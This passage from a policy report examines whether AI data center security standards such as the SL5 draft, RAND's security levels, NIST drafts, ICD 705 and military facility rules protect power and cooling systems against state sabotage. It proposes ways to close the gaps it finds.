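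Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation, because sabotage is meant to disrupt a dangerous project, not to punish an earlier attack. This is true of the disruption itself, but sabotage works as a warning only if the victim understands who did it and why. If a chiller failure looks like an accident, the attacker avoids retaliation but sends no warning, whereas claiming responsibility makes the warning clear but retaliation more likely.

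Countries may also be more willing to attack data centers than they seemed when the debate began. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that countries regarded missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's use of drones against data centers as an example of how one country can reduce another's AI capability. They also treat electricity and water as targets, but their model is qualitative and does not estimate the delay an attack would cause.

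### Whether weeks of delay would be worth it

The value of a delay to the attacker depends on how far ahead the victim is. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A five-day outage would close about 3 percent of that gap, while a 68-day delay would close more than a third if it held back the whole American effort and not just one run. A company with domestic competitors nearly as advanced could lose two months without its country losing its lead.

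A delay of weeks would matter more if AI began to automate its own development. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a short lead could then become a large advantage in capability. They expect the process to take months or years, which would give rivals time to intervene. MIRI thinks it could plausibly move too fast for anyone to respond. MIRI also argues that the threat of a delay would be a weak deterrent to a country that expects success to bring world dominance. A rival might therefore find a delay worth causing even if threatening one would not deter the project.

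Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it delays American AI development by at least six months. He gives about a 25 percent chance that China will fear being disempowered, act on that fear and cause a delay that long, and make the United States back down. His estimate includes missile strikes and nuclear attacks, so the chance that tampering with power and cooling alone could do this must be lower. None of the four cases in the example reaches six months. To cause such a delay through facility systems, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes a very long time to replace at a project with no backup site, or hit many companies' campuses at once.

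Using an implant may also expose it, and operators elsewhere would then inspect the same equipment. A state with access to a rival's cooling plant might therefore save that access for a crisis, to use alongside other attacks, instead of using it on one ordinary training run.

Some supporters of MAIM do not want data centers to become too hard to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy protection as preparing to bid for dominance. Delaney lists going without the highest level of cybersecurity as an option for people who prefer mutual vulnerability to a race. Spare parts and off-site checkpoints are easier to justify, because every operator also needs them for fires, storms and ordinary breakdowns.

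## Whether isolation standards cover building systems

An operator that wants an isolated campus usually follows a security standard to decide what to isolate. If the standard covers only the computers and their data, an attacker could still shut down the cooling at a campus that meets it. The standards for AI data centers are mostly drafts, and they borrow from older US rules for federal computers, classified rooms and military buildings. Those rules differ widely in how they treat building controls.

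### The SL5 draft

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the level of AI security meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of a standard for it in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft, plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

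The draft's objectives are confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that outsiders should be unable to read the protected models and research, alter them, or stop the owner from using them. Thiergart and colleagues also note that rival states have strong reasons to prevent a company from developing advanced AI, as well as to steal it. Protection against sabotage of the cooling plant therefore falls within the draft's stated purpose.

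Most of the detailed requirements are meant to protect secrecy. The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which contain the protected network, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A Red Zone is a continuous enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling, and openings for ventilation, power and fire suppression must not weaken it. This keeps intruders and stray signals from passing through the gap around a pipe, but it does not restrict who can program the chiller connected to that pipe.

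A BMS that shares a network with the protected computers must be in a Red Zone. The draft forbids outside network connections and wireless devices there, and an employee with the highest clearance must escort every visiting technician. These rules would also exclude a coolant distribution unit with a cellular radio from the computer hall. But a BMS with no path to the protected computers can be in a Black Zone, where the draft sets no rules for its outside connections. An operator could therefore meet the draft's own requirements with chillers that the manufacturer controls over the internet.

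Moving all the cooling equipment into a Red Zone is impractical because chillers and cooling towers have to release heat into the open air.

The draft's open questions include "shared infrastructure isolation (power, cooling, fire suppression) between distributed Red Zones". If two zones shared a chilled-water plant, an attacker could shut down both by stopping that plant. But giving each zone its own plant would not protect either plant from a compromised controller.

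The draft also lets the operator decide how seriously to take sabotage. It applies only part of Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US standard for secure intelligence rooms. Which part applies depends on whether the operator is worried only about theft of model weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and other threats.

### Whether the supply chain controls reach the chillers

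The draft contains 43 controls, or security requirements, from a NIST catalog called SP 800-53, with added guidance for AI. Several supply chain controls apply specifically to AI processors. For example, the buyer must test a sample of the processors before accepting delivery, and the makers must protect them against tampering during design and manufacture. None of the added guidance mentions a chiller, a UPS or a BMS.

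Other supply chain controls are general enough to cover building systems. Operators must keep an inventory of all their suppliers, ranked by importance, and use more than one supplier for critical components where feasible. They must also inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays. An operator could claim to meet the standard whether it counts a UPS controller as critical hardware and X-rays it or limits the term to servers and network equipment.

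The draft is more specific about network encryptors, the devices that scramble traffic between sites. Each link needs at least two from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. This protects secrecy, but the link goes down if either device stops. If each encryptor had a 1 percent chance of leaking and a 1 percent chance of stopping, all independent, a pair would leak 0.01 percent of the time but stop about 2 percent of the time. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for these encryptors as another open question.

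Chillers from two manufacturers would have to work side by side, with each able to carry the load alone. The draft's general advice on supplier diversity permits this but does not require it.

### The controls beneath the draft

A requirement missing from the document may not be an oversight. Thiergart and colleagues call it a partial overlay, meaning that it adds to the NIST catalog and leaves the original requirements in place. They say SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which are standard selections from the catalog. A later version will show how the overlay and baselines fit together.

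The SL5 draft uses only three controls from the catalog's physical and environmental family, which cover escorts, entrance vestibules and electromagnetic emissions. The family has many more controls (NIST, 2020), including ones that require the owner to protect power equipment and cabling from damage, provide an uninterruptible power supply, maintain fire detection and suppression, keep the temperature within set limits, and protect the emergency power shutoff from unauthorized use. The catalog also has a separate family for contingency planning.

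These controls help against sabotage as well as breakdowns, but they deal more with the service the plant provides than with the computers that run it. A cooling plant that holds the right temperature satisfies the temperature control even if a contractor can change its program from home. The catalog's strict rules for passwords, remote access and software changes apply to a chiller controller only if the operator treats it as part of a system the catalog covers.

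NIST has already done much of the work of adapting the SP 800-53 catalog to OT. According to the National Academies' *The Gates Are Open* (2024), the proceedings of a workshop on federal buildings, NIST's latest OT security guide includes guidance tailored to SP 800-53. A future SL5 standard could require operators to apply that guidance to their power and cooling controls, which would be quicker than writing new rules.

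The other baselines that Thiergart and colleagues plan to use include FedRAMP High, the strictest civilian requirements for government cloud services, and CNSSI 1253, an instruction for national security systems. Under CNSSI 1253, a system's owner rates its need for confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, so a system can need the strictest secrecy and only modest protection against outages. An AI company that wanted the strictest power and cooling controls would have to rate its training cluster high for availability as well.

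The draft is supposed to cover whatever an operator must plan years ahead, which includes much of the power and cooling equipment, so its being a partial overlay does not fully justify leaving that equipment out. A company that wants an SL5 campus in 2028 may order its chillers and turbines before a later version of the standard covers them.

### RAND's security levels

The SL5 label comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which the research organization RAND (2024) described five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. The study covers only theft, copying or mimicry of a model's weights. It acknowledges that protecting a model's availability is also important but leaves it out of scope.

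At Level 5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. Everyone with physical access is supervised, and the protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. RAND thought that no company could reach this level in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

One maintenance rule bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault in production. The rule makes sense as a defense against theft, because a technician's laptop could carry secrets out. But if the cooling controls were on the same network, the rule could also prolong an outage caused by sabotage. An operator can avoid much of this conflict between security and availability by keeping approved diagnostic computers on site and putting the cooling controls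 on their own isolated network.

RAND does cite the breach of the retailer Target, in which attackers broke into a heating and ventilation contractor and used its access to reach customer data. The example supports RAND's concern with theft, but the same kind of access would give a more direct route to someone who wanted to turn off the cooling.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models. The buildings would use data diodes, strict separation between systems, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as designed. The stated aims are confidentiality and integrity. RAND recommends these buildings for uses including emergency response, where an outage could be as harmful as a leak, so their power and cooling would need equally careful design.

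### NIST's draft and its workshop

The White House's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST published an early contribution, draft SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) concentrates on the computing environment, meaning processors, storage, management software and user access.

The draft explicitly excludes building systems. It says a complete security program must also consider the site perimeter, the building, and the OT that manages power and cooling, which a related NIST effort will cover. It warns that attacks on power and cooling can deny service, but it does not explain how to protect equipment such as chillers.

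After explaining the limited scope, Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" and "AI data center computing environment" interchangeably, so a manager who turned straight to the recommendations could take them as advice for the whole site.

Some of the recommendations would help after an attack on the plant. The draft advises regular checkpoints, spare hardware, and software that can continue a job after some processors fail. It also warns about weaknesses in baseboard management controllers, whose temperature readings an operator could use to check the BMS.

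Facilities received more attention at a NIST workshop held a few days before the draft came out. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the Pentagon's high-performance computing program helped organize the workshop, and the topics included OT, construction and power. The agenda (NIST, 2026) listed four discussion groups, one of them on facilities, and a 100-minute session on OT, construction and physical security on the second day.

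Speakers in that session discussed protecting mechanical and electrical systems, and using AI to manage liquid cooling. Luis Cosio, one of the SL5 drafters, presented "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centers. The title of his talk refers to secure work areas and protection against emanations, which suggests that AI705 is still mainly about secrecy. The workshop shows that standards writers are working on facility security, but a discussion does not give operators a published requirement to follow.

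### Gap analyses and a European specification

Two policy groups have looked for gaps in the existing standards. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, drew on input from 21 experts. It says no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers and recommends developing one in phases. Its case rests largely on the theft of model weights, which are valuable and easy to use once stolen, but also too large to memorize and hard to copy secretly.

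The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of a site that trains advanced AI for a single owner. It finds that the standards were not designed for such a site, though many of their controls remain useful. It also says that protecting operational technology (OT) matters more when the attacker is a capable state.

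The foundation's near-term recommendations mostly concern computing systems. They include protecting checkpoints and treating the server management network as one of the most sensitive on the site, because an intruder there could spread across the whole cluster. The same reasoning applies to a BMS that can change the cooling for every server, so an operator could extend the recommendation to it without waiting for a new standard.

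A 2026 specification from ETSI, a European standards organization, goes further on continued operation. It calls for AI computing platforms to recover training after cyberattacks and keep services available in abnormal conditions, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. These requirements address the consequences of an outage, so an operator still needs separate rules to keep attackers out of the equipment that could cause one.

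### Utilities in a secure intelligence room

ICD 705 governs secure intelligence rooms, which the US government calls sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). According to Thiergart and colleagues, its detailed specifications mainly cover perimeter construction, intrusion alarms, access control, soundproofing and TEMPEST measures.

Utilities matter in a SCIF because they pass through its walls. A person could climb in through a large air duct, and voices could carry out through a smaller one, so the specifications call for bars, sound baffles or other treatment. They also require backup power for the intrusion alarms, which must work during a blackout, whereas the computers can shut down without exposing the secrets.

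The technical specifications do address building controls. They call for the owner to record environmental controls, power controls and UPS units in the SCIF and to identify outside connections to the building systems that serve it. This inventory could reveal a forgotten modem. But its purpose, like that of the rest of the directive, is mainly to keep information from getting out through devices such as a connected thermostat.

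That emphasis is reasonable for the offices and meeting rooms that the rules mostly apply to. If the cooling fails in an office, staff can lock up the documents and go home, but a cooling failure in an AI data center would stop a training run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705 or special additions for AI data centers.

### The military's rules for building controls

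The US military covers building controls in a separate set of construction rules. HPAC Engineering's *Design Guidance for Cybersecuring Facility-Related Control Systems* reports that the Defense Department issued the first version of these rules, UFC 4-010-06, in September 2016. It was written for the architects, engineers and operators of the department's buildings, and it covered utility controls and fire and life safety systems as well as ordinary building controls.

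The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems (FRCS)* (2023) revised these rules. *Implementing UFC 4-010-06 Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems* (Weinstein, 2024), a presentation by a Navy facilities official, quotes their scope as "all facility-related control systems which include a network". That includes systems whose networks are cut off from the internet. A stand-alone controller with no network seems to fall outside the wording, although it could contain code set to trigger on a certain date.

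The Department of Defense has marked the 2023 edition canceled, but military builders have continued to work from it. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Design and Construction of Control Systems* (2026), a bulletin issued in February, cites that edition and a model specification for construction contracts. The bulletin applies to both temporary and permanent construction.

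The Department of the Air Force (2026) says in its guidance on these systems that the aim of managing cyber risk is to keep infrastructure "always available" for its mission. ICD 705 does not put comparable emphasis on availability. The Committee on National Security Systems has also published an overlay that adapts the controls in CNSSI 1253 to industrial control systems.

According to Burns & McDonnell's *Cybersecurity Now Defines How DoD Facilities Are Designed and Delivered*, a revision of the military's general building rules also makes cybersecurity a defined design deliverable and holds every discipline accountable for it. The engineering firm sells this kind of work, but the approach makes sense because a mechanical engineer who chooses a chiller with a permanent remote connection is making a security decision, even if no security specialist is involved.

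A military data center that handles sensitive intelligence can therefore fall under both ICD 705, which protects its secrets, and the construction rules, which protect its building systems. A private company that copies only ICD 705's SCIF rules would leave its building systems without that protection. This gap is the strongest evidence for the claim that AI isolation programs neglect building systems, because the government already had a model for covering them.

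### Whether the military follows through

Written rules do not guarantee that anyone fixes the equipment. In a law for fiscal year 2017, Congress told the military to evaluate cyber weaknesses in its critical infrastructure, meaning assets whose loss would severely harm its missions. The DoD Inspector General (2025) began auditing the military's response, but narrowed the audit to the Navy after finding that the Navy had no plan for dealing with the weaknesses the evaluations had revealed.

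MeriTalk reports that a later audit found the Air Force had made progress, but that too few staff and poor communication had left some high-risk weaknesses unresolved.

Both audits measured progress on known weaknesses rather than compliance with the construction rules, and military critical infrastructure includes much more than building controls. The audits are therefore indirect evidence about chillers and UPS units, but they show that an organization with detailed rules and mandatory evaluations can still leave serious flaws in place. An AI company that pays for an assessment of its cooling plant needs to decide in advance who will repair what the assessors find, and with what budget.

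### The documents compared

The table includes the main standards and benchmarks. "Secrecy" means keeping information from leaving, and "operation" means keeping the equipment running.

| Document | Main aim | Coverage of building systems | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Both in principle, mostly secrecy in detail | Openings in the perimeter, but no specific rules for power and cooling controllers | Voluntary draft, version 0.1 |
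| Security levels from RAND | Secrecy of model weights | Outside the study's scope | Research benchmarks from 2024 |
| SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson | Both, for the computing environment | Left to a related effort | Draft, comment period over |
| SP 800-53 from NIST | Both | Power, fire and temperature, plus controllers if the owner includes them | In use, and the basis for federal baselines |
| ICD 705 | Secrecy | Utilities and building controls as possible routes in or out | In force for SCIFs |
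| UFC 4-010-06 from the Department of Defense | Operation and protection from intruders | Yes, if the control system includes a network | 2023 edition canceled, though 2026 military guidance cites the criteria |

The AI documents published so far mostly leave building systems out of their isolation programs, but US government practice as a whole does not. NIST has said it intends to fill its part of the gap.

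### Different aims, owners and budgets

Putting theft first is reasonable because stolen weights cannot be made secret again, while most power and cooling failures end once the equipment is repaired. RAND also chose weights because they are relatively manageable to protect. But these reasons are weaker for a model still in training, when a rival may gain more from delaying the work than from copying an unfinished model.

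Many AI companies also rent some of their data center space. The tenant protects its servers while the landlord runs the chillers, and a utility or a separate power company may supply the electricity. The security company Nozomi Networks points out in *Data Center Infrastructure* that utilities have their own cybersecurity rules. A tenant that adopts the SL5 standard can impose it on the landlord's equipment only if the lease provides for it.

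Even when one company owns everything, different departments often manage the two sides. Tenable's *The shift from server racks to operational continuity in data center security* argues that facility and security teams do not talk to each other enough. Tenable and Nozomi both sell products for this problem, so their descriptions are not neutral. The Air Force audit partly supports them, since it also blamed poor communication.

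Facility and security departments budget for different things. A facility manager normally has to keep the plant running at low cost, and remote service from the manufacturer helps with that. A security manager may have money for monitoring the servers but none for a second make of chiller. Uptime Intelligence found that even operators that separate OT from their other networks often connect them for maintenance and reporting.

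A simple calculation shows why an owner may hesitate to pay for better protection. Suppose protecting the plant of a 100-megawatt campus costs an extra $5 million a year. At Cleanview's estimate of roughly $11 million a year per megawatt, the campus earns about $3 million a day. Preventing a five-day outage would save about $15 million, so the protection would have to prevent one every three years to pay for itself. Preventing a 68-day outage once every 41 years would also cover the cost.

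An owner that expects only short outages may therefore decide that the protection costs too much. Its government might disagree if it considered the training run important to national security, but the government would not be paying for the protection.

### Critical infrastructure status

Governments could change those incentives by treating AI data centers as critical infrastructure, the services and facilities that a country depends on. The US list of 16 critical sectors, which the White House confirmed in 2024, does not include data centers as a separate sector, although many belong to the information technology sector. Britain gave data centers critical status in September 2024.

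The security requirements that come with a critical-sector designation depend on the country. Nozomi says the designation carries strict requirements for cyber and physical security, but in the United States it mainly gives a company access to government advice, shared threat information and voluntary programs. Binding duties come from other laws, such as the ones that give the electricity industry its security standards. A new US designation alone would not force an operator to disconnect its chillers from the internet.

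European law does more, because the NIS2 directive covers companies that provide data center services, and a 2024 regulation under it requires them to keep failures of supporting utilities from interrupting their operations. But the directive's introduction excludes data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. An AI developer that trains models in its own data center might therefore not have these duties, though one that rents space from a data center company would benefit from its landlord's.

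Congress is also considering new rules. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a package that Senator Mark Warner presented in July, with proposals on AI infrastructure and national security. Such a law could cover the plant directly, whatever sector the data center belongs to. It should define the covered equipment by whether it can stop the computers, because a definition based on access to data would leave out most chillers.

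Critical status may have a drawback for an isolated site, because reporting duties and government inspections create more records of how the plant works and more visitors who need access. Regulators would have to protect those records as carefully as the operator does, since a list of a campus's controllers and known flaws would be very useful to a saboteur.

### What closing the gap would take

Under the SL5 draft, how strictly a device is treated depends mainly on whether it can reach protected information. The simplest change would be to widen the standards' scope by adding a second test based on whether the device can stop or damage the protected computers. A chiller controller with no access to any model would then still need restricted programming, no outside connection and an approved copy of its software for comparison.

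This second test can be met without putting the chillers inside a SCIF. The controls that matter most for secrecy, such as soundproofing and high-grade shielding, would do little to protect a water pump from sabotage. A third type of zone, between Red and Black, could require locked cabinets, escorted technicians and an isolated control network without a full enclosure. The military's construction rules and NIST's OT guide already cover many of the details.

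The standards should also require a test of continued operation. For example, inspectors could disconnect the BMS while the computers run at full load and see whether the local controls keep the cooling working. That would be better evidence than a list of the site's backup equipment.

Someone independent would then have to confirm that an operator meets the standard. The SL5 draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its secure zones, though Thiergart and colleagues question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The officer may also have no authority over a landlord's plant. In a study of how to enforce AI security standards, RAND describes four options:

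- The government could set and enforce standards for developers of high-risk models.
- It could authorize developers that want to supply federal agencies.
- An industry group could certify companies that comply.
- Companies could regulate themselves while the government helps with standards, intelligence and technical expertise.

Government enforcement would give inspectors the most power to examine a landlord's or supplier's equipment, but it would probably take the longest to set up. An industry group could start sooner and write model contract terms for landlords and equipment makers. Large buyers could use the same terms to demand chillers and turbines that work without a permanent connection.

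Thiergart and colleagues give no cost estimates, but the cost would depend heavily on when the work began. Specifying a separate control network in the original design mainly adds cable, switches and engineering time. Adding one to a working campus could mean replacing controllers and shutting down parts of the cooling. Requiring a separate network in the first contracts would cost less than adding it later, even if the final standard were still years away.
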